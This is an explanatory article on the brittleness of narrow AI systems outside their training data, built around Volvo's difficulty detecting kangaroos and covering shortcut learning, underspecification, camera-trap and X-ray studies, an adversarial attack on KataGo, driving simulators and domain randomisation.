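# The brittleness of narrow AI systems outside their training data, and the case of unfamiliar obstacles

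## The kangaroo case and the terms it requires

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence, is a sharp loss of performance when a system meets inputs unlike those in its training, even if a person would find the change trivial. It mostly affects narrow systems, which are trained for one task, such as driving a car or reading X-rays. A narrow system can do its task well for years and then fail on something its makers never thought of. The best-known cases come from driving, because almost anything can appear on a public road, and the standard example involves a Volvo and a kangaroo.

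In late June 2017 David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the company's Large Animal Detection system could not handle kangaroos. The system watches the road for deer, elk and caribou, warns the driver and then brakes (Matthews, 2017). Volvo had been studying kangaroos for 18 months at Tidbinbilla, a nature reserve near Canberra, but the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) reported that it still had no reliable way to detect them. Pickett said that a kangaroo in mid-hop "actually looks like it's further away", then looks closer when it lands. In the fuller version of his remarks in CGTN's *Volvo's self-driving car "confused" by hopping kangaroos*, he added that a kangaroo's outline changes depending on whether it is sitting by the road, standing there or moving. The system has to learn that these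 are all the same animal, just as it has to learn that short people, tall people and people in coats are all people.

Volvo's managing director in Australia, Kevin McCann, said the company would solve the problem by 2020. He added that "a driverless car does not yet exist", so learning to recognise kangaroos was part of developing one (SiliconANGLE, *Volvo’s self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia’s kangaroo*, 2017). Volvo had also been confident in 2013, when a director, Hakan Abrahamsson, said the prototype would "of course" detect kangaroos once engineers had mapped what they look like and calibrated for them (GoAuto, *Volvo readying roo recognition*, 2013). In 2016 a company spokesman, Jim Nichols, was already describing the Australian version as a kangaroo detector, but in 2017 Pickett said "first we have to start identifying the roo".

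It is unclear whether Volvo ever fixed the fault. In August 2026, Volvo Cars announced its newest animal feature, which passes warnings of large animals from one car to others. The company is offering it in Europe, the United States and Canada. Zheng (2026) reports in *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* that Australia has Tesla's supervised driving system on its roads and may get Waymo's robotaxis.

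### What Volvo was testing

The retold version of this case is mostly wrong or doubtful. In it, a self-driving car, sometimes one that learned to drive in a simulator, failed because it had never seen a kangaroo.

The "self-driving" description is only partly accurate. Just Auto described the cars at Tidbinbilla as autonomous prototypes of the XC90, a large Volvo SUV, on test there since the last quarter of 2015, but the system that struggled with kangaroos was a driver aid. When Volvo Cars announced the research in October 2015, it described a system that would use radar and a camera to detect a kangaroo, warn an inattentive driver and brake hard if a crash was imminent. Its engineer Martin Magnusson said the technology was not meant to take responsibility away from drivers. A self-driving car would need the same ability, which is presumably why the two were conflated in headlines.

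The kangaroo case does not involve a simulator, which is a program that generates roads, traffic and sensor readings so that driving software can practise or be tested without a car. Volvo Cars' *We're using AI and virtual worlds* explained in 2025 that the company now uses computer-generated scenes, but its animal detector was developed from film of real animals. *Volvo Car Corporation develops technology to avoid collisions with wild animals* describes how a development team spent an evening at a safari park in 2011, driving very slowly along a trail where fodder had been laid out and recording the moose, red deer and fallow deer that came to eat it. By 2012, Volvo Cars was listing horses as well.

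That evening is a small, concrete piece of what engineers call a training distribution, which is the range of situations in a system's training data and how often each one occurs. The frequencies matter as much as the range, because a detector may learn next to nothing about a species that appears in three frames out of a million. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training distribution lacks or almost lacks. A kangaroo was plainly out of distribution for a detector that had learned from Swedish film.

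An animal's movement and position could also put it outside the system's range. In the owner's manual for the 2017 S90, the sedan in which Volvo first sold the feature, Volvo Cars' *Detecting obstructions with City Safety* gives examples of large animals that are standing still or moving slowly and have a clear outline. The system needs to see them straight from the side. The manual warns that it may miss animals that are running, that face the car or have their backs to it, or that stand out poorly from the background. A moose galloping across the road could therefore be a problem too, so "it handles moose but not kangaroos" overstates how well the car detects moose. Volvo does not attribute these limits to the animals that stood eating fodder in its training data, and a still animal seen from the side is easier to recognise whatever the training data.

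The claim that the car had never seen a kangaroo is doubtful. By June 2017, Volvo's engineers had had a year and a half to collect kangaroo footage, which was the stated purpose of the 2015 trip. If that footage was used to develop the software being tested, kangaroos were no longer strictly out-of-distribution and the system was failing anyway. Otherwise, the system failed on an animal it had not been trained on, which is the version people remember. The public accounts do not establish which happened, so the case is weaker evidence for any particular theory of brittleness than its fame suggests.

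The same manual gives an example of a closed class list, a fixed set of object types that a detector can report. It must mislabel or miss anything else. The S90's list had four entries: vehicles, cyclists, large animals and pedestrians. A cyclist had to be an adult on an adult's bicycle, and a pedestrian had to be at least 80 centimetres tall. A detector of this type can classify a kangaroo as a large animal, mistake it for something else on the list, or report nothing.

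### How a hop can turn into a distance error

According to press reports, the distance problem arose because the system used the road surface as its reference point. Volvo has not published its method, so the following explanation uses simple geometry to reproduce the symptom Pickett described and may not match Volvo's algorithm.

A single camera measures direction but not distance, so a small animal nearby and a large one far away can fill the same patch of the image. One simple way to estimate distance is to assume that the animal's feet touch a flat road. The distance can then be calculated from the camera's known height above the road and the angle of the feet below the horizon. This assumption works for cars, pedestrians and moose because they stay on the ground. Gilboy points out in *Volvo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Understand Kangaroos* that testing on moose hid the method's weakness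 for this reason.

Now let the feet leave the road. Call the camera's height H, the true distance d, and the height of the feet above the road z. The line of sight from the camera to the feet drops by H − z over the distance d. The software, believing that the feet are on the road, extends that line until it has dropped by the full H, and so places the animal at

estimated distance = d × H / (H − z)

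If the camera is 1.4 metres above the ground, the animal's feet are half a metre up and the animal is 40 metres away, the estimated distance is 40 × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 62 metres. When the animal lands, z returns to zero and the estimate falls back to 40. A walking moose that lifts every hoof by five centimetres would produce an error of about a metre and a half, too small to notice.

At this height of hop, the formula overestimates every distance by 56%, whether the animal is near or far. The error grows quickly with the height of the hop. If the feet rose level with the camera, the line of sight would never reach the road and the formula would give no answer.

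The change in the estimate may do more harm than the size of the error. An animal takes about a third of a second to rise half a metre. In that time a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly nine metres, so the true distance shrinks from 40 metres to 31 while the estimate grows from 40 to 48. Software that works out speed from successive positions would calculate that the kangaroo was moving away. When the animal comes down, the estimated distance would shrink far faster than the true distance. At that speed the car covers 40 metres in 1.4 seconds and 62 metres in 2.2. Volvo advertised that its computer reacted within 0.05 seconds, but such a quick reaction helps little if the distance estimate is wrong by 0.8 seconds of travel.

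Volvo's system had a radar as well as a camera, and radar measures distance directly, without any assumption about feet or roads. Neither Pickett's remarks nor the press coverage explains why the radar did not correct the camera. Two guesses are that the system relied on the camera for the animal's position once it had used the camera to identify the animal, or that the radar echo from a kangaroo may have been too weak to use.

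### From the sensor to the brakes

Following one object through such a system helps show where the system can go wrong. Volvo's design is a convenient example because it is simple and Nichols, the company's spokesman, described it in some detail to Schmitz in *Man or Moose?* (2016).

The radar, in the grille, detects that something is ahead. The camera, high in the windscreen, identifies it using what Nichols called a database of thousands of images of pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. Together, the sensors also determine its position and direction. This stage produces an object list, a running table of each object's type, position and speed, with entries such as "large animal, 40 metres, crossing from the left". All later stages use this list and not the image.

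Next comes the plan. In a self-driving car the planner chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of everything on the list. In a driver aid the choice is much smaller, namely whether to do nothing, sound a warning or brake. Last, the car carries out the decision. Volvo built the recognising and the deciding as separate pieces of work, and its 2011 announcement says so: while one part of the project taught the system to recognise animals, another was settling how and when it should respond. (Many newer driving systems train one large network to go from camera images to driving actions, with no list in the middle that an engineer could inspect. They can fail in the same ways, but it is harder to find out where.)

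The kangaroo story runs together three faults that belong to different places in this sequence.

Failing to identify the animal is an error in the type column, and on its own it can be harmless. A car that mistakes a kangaroo for a deer will still brake for it.

Failing to locate the kangaroo is an error in the position column, which a correct name does not fix. The entry "Kangaroo, 62 metres" is dangerous if the kangaroo is 40 metres away.

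The remaining fault is failing to treat the animal as an obstacle, meaning anything that blocks the car's planned path. A system could correctly locate a solid object in its lane and measure its distance, yet still drive on because its planner isn't designed to stop for that kind of object, or for one it can't classify.

Volvo's system may fail to react to an object if it cannot identify it. Nichols told Schmitz that the car responds in basically the same way to a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal, but the system must first confirm that the object is real, which it does by identifying it. A later manual for Australian cars, Volvo Cars' *Detection of surroundings and traffic*, describes the same requirement. The car may be able to warn or intervene "if the object is accurately identified", and new modes of transport and obstacles with an "unknown silhouette" are among the things that can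 prevent this. The requirement is sensible because radar also picks up echoes from bridges, drain covers and drink cans, and a car that braked for every one of them would risk being hit from behind.

Pickett's remarks are evidence that the car had trouble identifying kangaroos and judging where they were. They don't show how the car would have responded to a kangaroo it had located correctly but couldn't identify.

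Finding that out takes a closed-loop test, in which the system's own actions determine what it meets next. If it brakes late, the animal is nearer in the next instant, and the software has to deal with that too. Engineers could also run the detector over the film from Tidbinbilla and count the frames in which it finds the animal and puts it at the right distance. That would be a fair check of naming and locating but a poor check of the driving, because the film continues in the same way whether or not the software decides to brake. Repeating a closed-loop test a thousand times with live kangaroos would be impractical, so researchers mostly use simulators, where they can make an animal hop into the lane as often as they like.

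Suppose a car fails to stop for a kangaroo although every part of it is working. People who work on the problem disagree about what a system lacks when it fails to stop for something new, and each answer would lead an engineer to build something different. The car may have lacked training footage of kangaroos hopping, at dusk, from in front. Others hold that it didn't need to know what a kangaroo is, and would have stopped in time if it had measured accurately enough which parts of the road ahead were occupied. It may instead have lacked the general idea of a thing in the way, which a child has on first meeting a kangaroo. Or it may have lacked a way to notice that its readings had stopped making sense, such as a large animal appearing to jump twenty metres away and back within a second, and to slow down until they made sense again.

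## Why narrow training makes a system brittle

What training optimises explains why a car may do very well in its makers' own tests but fail to stop for a kangaroo.

A trained system is a rule that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as "brake". Engineers collect examples labeled with the right answers, and a program adjusts the rule's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the average error over those examples is as small as it can get. The engineers then measure the error on examples they held back. Both sets come from the same source, the training distribution P. Training and testing therefore concern only the error on P, which is the chance that the rule gives a wrong answer on a random example from P.

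Training accuracy is an average, so a rule that gets every kangaroo wrong loses only 0.0003 percentage points of accuracy if kangaroos appear in three of every million training images, and nothing if they never appear. If the car then drives on a road with a different distribution, Q, where one image in fifty contains a kangaroo, the same rule gets at least 2% of images wrong, because training did little or nothing to correct it.

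### What theory can guarantee

Mathematicians have worked out how much a low error on P guarantees about Q. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For rules with two possible answers, such as "swerve" and "keep going", they proved that

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The term d(P, Q) measures the distance between the two distributions. Any two rules that the training could have produced disagree at some rate on P and at some rate on Q, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates across all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of the errors on P and Q that a single rule can reach.

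The proof compares the trained rule, r, with the rule that has the lowest joint error, b. On Q, r can be wrong only where b is wrong or where r and b disagree. Their disagreement rate on Q exceeds their rate on P by at most ½ d. On P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these terms shows that r's error on Q is at most its error on P plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of b's errors on P and Q.

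Engineers can estimate the distance from unlabelled pictures, which makes it practical to use. (The full theorem has an extra term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.) In principle, Volvo could have compared Swedish and Australian film in this way before anyone had labelled a kangaroo. But it would have needed the Australian film, and engineers don't know to collect film of obstacles they haven't thought of.

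Suppose that 2% of what the car meets on Q is new material that P never contained, such as kangaroos. A large network is flexible enough that training could have produced either of two rules that agree on everything in P and disagree on all the new material. Half the distance is then at least 2%. Even if the error on Q is only two points higher than on P, the car could be hitting every kangaroo. If Q consists only of kangaroos, half the distance is 100%, so we learn only that the error is at most 100%.

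The bound is an upper limit, so a rule may still do well on things that weren't in its training data, but the theory gives no reason to expect it. With obstacles, λ is probably not the difficulty. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a large λ means no available rule does well on both distributions. People brake for both moose and kangaroos, so a good rule for both presumably exists, though training on moose may still produce a different one.

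### The sign and the object

In a toy example, a driving system has to decide whether to swerve out of its lane. In every training scene with a blocked lane, a road crew has put a warning sign in front of the object. Two simple rules fit the training scenes, and they lead to different decisions only in scenes that the training lacked.

| Scene | In training? | "Swerve if sign" | "Swerve if object" |
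|---|---|---|---|
| No object, no sign | Yes | Right | Right |
| Object and sign | Yes | Right | Right |
| Object, no sign | No | Hits the object | Right |
| Sign, no object | No | Swerves for nothing | Right |

Both rules work perfectly on any number of scenes from P, because more data from P only adds scenes of the same two kinds. A test on held-back scenes from P can't distinguish the rules either. But if the sign is removed, a system using the sign rule steers into the object, while one using the object rule goes around it.

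Here the two rules never disagree on P and always disagree on Q, so half the distance is 1. The joint error is 0 because the object rule is right everywhere. The bound is therefore 0 + 1 + 0, or 100%. On Q, the sign rule's error is 100% and the object rule's is 0. Both errors are within the bound, so we can't use it to tell which rule the car has.

One possible fix is to add training scenes with an object and no sign. If these scenes make up 1% of the data, the sign rule has an error of 1% and the object rule still has none, so a training program that always found the best rule would select the object rule.

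A driving system may detect signs more reliably than objects, because signs are bright, flat and standardised, while the things that block lanes vary widely in appearance. Suppose it misjudges whether a sign is present 0.1% of the time and whether an object is present 2% of the time, and that 1% of its training scenes show a blocked lane with no sign. A rule based on signs would then have an average error of about 1.1%, against 2% for a rule based on objects, so training that minimises average error would favour the sign rule. In blocked lanes with no sign, however, the sign rule would fail 99.9% of the time, while the object rule would still fail 2% of the time. The object rule would have the lower average error in training only if such scenes made up more than about 1.9% of the data.

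A real network can use both features at once, and engineers can penalise a crash more than a needless swerve, so the result would be less stark. But a large network can also easily memorise the exceptions. The sign is missing from only a hundred of the ten thousand scenes, so the network can learn to swerve at the sign and also at the particular grey wall or fallen tree in each of those hundred. It then makes no errors in training but has learned nothing that would help it avoid a sofa with no sign.

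Pushmeet Kohli, who led the safe and robust AI team at DeepMind, described this difficulty in an interview for Wiblin and Harris's *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (2019). Programmers used to write down how a program should behave. With machine learning, they give examples of what it should do, and the machine has to work out how to do it. Kohli said that such a description is "never complete, it's only partial". In the toy example, the ten billion scenes specify what to do when sign and object appear together, but not what to do when they don't.

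### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) deliberately produced one by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions, not their shapes.

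Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position, although people assume that the task is about shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. The network's design affected which rule it learned. It was fully connected, which means that every pixel has its own connections and position is easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

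The same problem occurs with natural photographs. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They doubt that larger datasets alone will fix this. The toy example supports them, because if cows usually stand on grass in the world, they will in a larger sample too. A driving network can likewise learn to use the car's own speed to decide whether to keep moving.

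A system can end up with a shortcut in two ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that people had focused too much on one of them, in which the shortcut really is the best rule on P. They cite a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested partly on information not visible in the skin, so the most accurate rule on that data had to use them. The sign has the same advantage when objects are harder to see.

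In other cases the good rule and the shortcut do equally well on P. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many rules that do equally well on P. Which one it returns then depends on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting values, and these rules may behave differently outside P.

One of their examples uses the standard model of epidemics instead of a neural network. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give a rate of 0.2 a day. Both pairs therefore fit the early case counts equally well, and more precise counts from those weeks would not help anyone choose between them. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first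 pair, and under 5% with the second.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition by training 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary test pictures they had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

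The copies also differed in which pictures they got wrong. Two copies disagreed about a quarter of the time on ordinary photographs and about half the time on ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in varied settings and positions. If the only problem had been a shortcut that was best on P, all 50 copies should have learned it and made the same mistakes.

### Brittleness in hand-written programs

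AI researchers complained of brittleness long before neural networks dominated the field. In the 1980s the leading commercial hope was the expert system, a program built from rules that people wrote after consulting specialists. McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) called such programs "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually did not detect their own limits.

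John McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It had variables for bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but none for illness or death. Used as intended, it did better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the diarrhoea needs urgent treatment, and without it the patient would most likely die long before then.

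MYCIN handled some unfamiliar inputs better. When a user entered the name of a bacterium that was not in its database, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but safe. The cholera advice was dangerous because MYCIN recognized every word of the input, but its rules were incomplete.

MYCIN did not learn from data, so the situations its developers had thought of took the place of a training distribution. McCarthy also reported that experts disagreed about how much the gaps mattered. Some would have let doctors use MYCIN if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy himself thought a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. A driver can similarly make up for gaps in a car's warning system, but a driverless car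 lacks that safeguard.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) made one of two proposals of the time to remove this brittleness. In *CYC*, they blamed it on a lack of general knowledge. When people's expertise fails them, they fall back on broader facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, or on analogies with other fields. A doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an invading army and look for a way to contain it. The team planned to spend a decade entering such knowledge into a database called CYC, by hand at first, with the program suggesting analogies as the database grew.

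John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted programs to overcome brittleness by learning. Bull and Kovacs, in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, quote a 1986 book in which Holland and his co-authors promise learning without the "brittleness" of most expert systems. *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on Holland's work, describes a program in which many if-then rules compete to act. Rules that lead to rewards grow stronger, and the program recombines successful rules to make new ones. It also describes how the rules form a hierarchy that starts with very general classes, such as "moving object" and "stationary object", and adds narrower ones with experience. When no narrow rule fits a situation, a general one still applies.

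That would suit a car well, since it can handle many obstacles by classifying them only as "stationary object in my lane". People used Holland's programs to control gas pipelines and model the stock market, but other learning methods have since become more popular. The hierarchy also helps only if the program forms the right general classes. A program that learned from the toy example could just as well have formed a general class of "places with a sign".

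### Animals, scans and games

The clearest test outside driving involves wildlife pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a network on 13,553 pictures taken on even days at ten locations, then tested it on pictures from odd days at those locations and on pictures from nine new locations. The region and the species stayed the same, so the test separated the effect of a new place from the effect of a new animal.

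The network misidentified the animal in 19% of pictures at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. More likely, the network relied on the backgrounds. A fixed camera photographs the same bush thousands of times, and if coyotes often pass that camera, the network can learn to associate the bush with coyotes.

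The background can't be the whole explanation, though. Beery and colleagues also trained a network on pictures cropped closely around the animal, which removes most of the bush. Errors fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. The cameras also differed in lighting and type, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

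Networks have improved much since 2018, but the problem persists. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) repeats the old complaint that such models "learn the cameras as much as the animals". In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, which can name more than 800,000 species, on 546 camera traps. They gave it a list of the species to expect at each site but no local training. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 sites and was between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Predicting how well it will do at a new site remains an open problem.

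*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Paul Fergus adapted a French model, DeepFaune, to British animals and tested it on 20,212 pictures from a citizen-science project, after removing any sequence that overlapped with the training data. The adapted model was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the latest version of the original. Much of this gap came from differences in labels, because DeepFaune reports "squirrel" where a British ecologist needs to know whether it is red or grey. When both models were scored on DeepFaune's coarser labels, the original reached 91.4%, slightly ahead of the adapted model. Fergus also found that training on a tenth of the British pictures gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them, and that starting from a newer general-purpose network raised accuracy to 90.6%.

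In medicine, the standard case is a network that learned to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The study by John Zech and colleagues, which Geirhos and colleagues summarise, found that the network had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token that staff place in the picture. Because the hospitals had different rates of pneumonia, identifying the hospital helped the network predict the diagnosis.

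Suppose, for example, that 30% of scans from one hospital show pneumonia and 2% from another, and that each hospital supplies half the data. A program that uses only the token to rank every scan from the first hospital as riskier would place a random sick patient above a random healthy one 76% of the time, counting ties as half. At a third hospital, where every scan has the same token, it would score 50%, no better than chance.

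A change of equipment can have less predictable effects. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point. The copies performed much alike on the types of camera used in training. On a new type of camera, their accuracy varied more, and two copies whose stated probabilities had been about equally reliable now differed markedly in reliability. The sample from the new camera had only 287 images, but chance would not easily explain the extra variation.

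Games make it easy to see where a program's training data ends, because the program generates that data itself by playing. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Researchers at the AI company Vicarious showed in 2017 that an agent that played the game well did badly after they moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen.

KataGo, a Go program that beats the best human players, learned mainly from games against itself, so it trained mostly on positions that arise when it plays itself. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for positions outside that set. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo overlooked until too late. Amateurs could beat this opponent. A strong amateur also learned the trick and used it successfully without a computer's help. In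 2024, some of the same researchers tested versions of KataGo with added defences, including training against the trick, and newly trained opponents still beat them.

KataGo's defeat is weaker evidence about kangaroos than the wildlife results are, because the researchers' program searched for a flaw through a very large number of games, and animals don't search for flaws in cars. The defeat does show that a system can be far better than people in situations like those it trained on and still have weaknesses that a beginner would not.

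### When better accuracy carries over

Accuracy on familiar data is usually a fairly good guide to accuracy elsewhere, so shortcuts and ties do not fully explain how a system performs on unfamiliar data. Besides the 50 copies of their smaller network, D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger one that had first been trained on 300 million images. It scored 86.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, about ten points more than the smaller network. On ObjectNet it scored 52.0%, compared with 25.9% for the smaller network, and on pixelated pictures 55.5%, compared with 19.7%. They cite several earlier studies in which more data and bigger models raised accuracy on difficult, altered pictures closely in line with ordinary accuracy.

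This is a serious argument against the more pessimistic readings of the toy example. It suggests that much of what improves a network's performance on familiar pictures, such as finer detection of edges and shapes, also helps with unfamiliar ones.

The pattern is weak or absent among systems that score about the same. Among the 50 copies, D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable link between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy on altered ones. They also fitted 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure from genes to British patients, then tested them on patients of other backgrounds. Accuracy on the two groups was only weakly linked (a correlation of 0.135). These results are consistent with the broader trend, because a ten-point difference in ordinary accuracy is informative even though a difference of a tenth of a point is mostly noise. But a company choosing between two finished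 driving systems may be comparing scores that close.

It can even reverse when the shortcut is the more accurate rule on P. With 1% of signs missing, the sign rule was right 98.9% of the time and the object rule 98%, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the sign rule, which hits objects that have no sign.

Retraining on local data can do similar damage. Jeon and colleagues report results for 20 of their camera traps, where they retrained BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled pictures from a site so far and tested it on the following period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. The past pictures contained few examples of many species, and the animals and scenery changed with the seasons. When the researchers adjusted only a small part of the network and gave rare species more weight, the average rose to 82.2%, so the local pictures were useful and the ordinary way of training on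 them had caused the drop.

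## The view that training data should be made more varied

The simplest response to the kangaroo problem is to put many more kinds of obstacle in the training data. People who favour this accept that a network may learn a shortcut whenever one fits its examples, so they propose varying the examples until the shortcuts no longer fit.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) argue most directly for more varied training data in *PlanT 2.0*. PlanT 2.0 is a privileged planner, a driving program that gets the exact positions of objects from a simulator instead of perceiving them. It had learned to react to the cones in one type of roadworks rather than to whatever was in its lane. The researchers attribute this to the lack of variety in its training data, and suggest that a wider range of obstacles would probably force it to learn "a geometric understanding of obstacles".

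Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis in several American cities, similarly argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own road recordings learns from limited experience. It has built one that also draws on a huge collection of ordinary video.

Rough arithmetic shows why variety could work. Suppose any given kind of obstacle has a 50% chance of having some irrelevant property, such as being orange. The chance that every kind in the training data has it is 50% for one kind, about 1 in 1,000 for ten kinds and about 1 in a million for twenty. If a network could detect 5,000 such properties, about five would fit every example by chance with ten kinds of obstacle, and the network could use any of them as a shortcut. With twenty kinds there would probably be none, and the network would have to use something that obstacles really have in common, such as taking up space in the lane.

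Variety does not depend on the number of pictures, since a million pictures of the same cone show only one kind of obstacle. PlanT 2.0 was trained on about 500,000 driving samples, but apart from vehicles, the only stationary obstacles in them came from roadworks.

The calculation also shows that adding new obstacles to the training data doesn't help if they share an irrelevant property with all the existing ones. The moose and deer that Volvo filmed all keep their feet on the road. If the system failed because it relied on this being true of every animal, film of cows and camels would not have fixed it, but film of anything that jumps might have.

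### A simulator's limited stock

Unusual obstacles are rare on real roads, so researchers who want more varied training data usually use simulators. But a conventional simulator contains only what someone has put into it.

The standard driving simulator in academic research is CARLA, an open-source program that runs on a game engine. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced it, describes how its developers built a town by laying out roads and sidewalks, placing houses, plants and traffic signs by hand, and marking where cars and people could appear. They used a stock of 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians to make two towns, one with 2.9 kilometres of road for training and one with 1.4 kilometres for testing. A car in the test town drove on new streets, but the buildings, vehicles and pedestrians around it came from the same stock used in training.

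Six years later, the stock of simulated objects and towns was still small. *SynDrone* (2023), which describes a dataset of simulated drone footage, lists 24 cars, six trucks, four motorbikes, three bicycles, 41 pedestrians and eight towns.

Researchers then add scripted events called scenarios, such as a parked car pulling out as the tested car approaches. Bench2Drive, a widely used test, has 44 scenarios with five short routes for each. To produce training data, researchers give a rule-based program the position of every object and have it drive through the scenarios. The network then learns to copy its driving.

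The network then usually faces the same scenarios in the test. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) object in *Fail2Drive* that it can do well by remembering them. Andreas Geiger wrote in a post quoted in Landymore's *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos*, "What looks like strong benchmark performance may just be strong memorization."

In one scenario, PlanT 2.0 learned to slow down for a parked car before the car moved, because no other scenario has the same arrangement of parked cars. When the model was trained without data from Town 13, where the official test routes are, its score fell from 28.6 to 13.4. The score reflects both how much of a route the model finishes and how many infractions it commits. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because Town 13 had supplied almost 40% of the data, so leaving it out also made the data less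 varied.

### Domain randomisation

Roboticists took up varied training data because it can also make up for a simulator's poor graphics. Their method, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's appearance and physics at random so that the real world looks like one more variation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) tested it on a robot that had to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture.

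Tobin's team trained its network on randomly varied simulated pictures, while many other researchers were trying to make their simulators more realistic. For each picture, a program put the target at a random spot on the table along with up to ten other objects. It covered every surface with a random colour, a gradient or a checkerboard. It shifted the camera by a few centimetres, tilted it slightly, and changed the number and position of the lights. Then it drew the scene and recorded the target's exact coordinates. The network learned to predict these coordinates from the picture.

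The researchers tested the networks on 480 real photographs. The error averaged about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy dropped markedly when the training data had fewer than 1,000 different textures.

The choice of what to vary also mattered. When the researchers left the other objects out of training, the error rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 centimetres on real pictures of the target alone, but from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres on real pictures with clutter. Testing only on pictures without clutter would have revealed almost none of this weakness.

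In another, more encouraging test, they trained a network to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, then put the real can among groceries the network had never seen. The robot still picked up the can in nine out of ten attempts, so the network had learned to ignore other objects in general, at least on a table.

Someone still had to choose how widely to vary each property. A range that is too narrow may not include real conditions, and one that is too wide may make the task too hard to learn. At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated this choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019).

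Training starts in a single simulated world, with values measured on the real robot, so the range for each quantity, such as friction or gravity, starts as a single value. The program then repeatedly picks one quantity, sets it to the top or bottom of its current range, draws the others at random from theirs, and measures how well the simulated hand does. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. It moves the end outwards by one step if the average is above a certain threshold, and back in if the average is below a lower one. Meanwhile, the hand practises in worlds drawn from the full ranges. By the end of training, gravity in the simulator varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8).

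The researchers measured the overall variety by averaging the logarithms of the ranges' widths:

H = (1/d) × [log(w₁) + log(w₂) + … + log(w_d)]

Here d is the number of quantities and w₁, w₂ and so on are the widths. Raising H by 0.1 makes the typical range about 10% wider.

They compared automatic ranges with manually set ones on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to a given position up to 50 times in a row. Both versions trained for the same time. By this measure, the automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide. The two did about equally well in simulation, averaging 40.5 successes with automatic ranges and 42.5 with manual ones. On the real hand, the automatic version averaged 13.3 successes and the manual version 2.7. Each had only ten real trials, but chance would not easily explain the gap.

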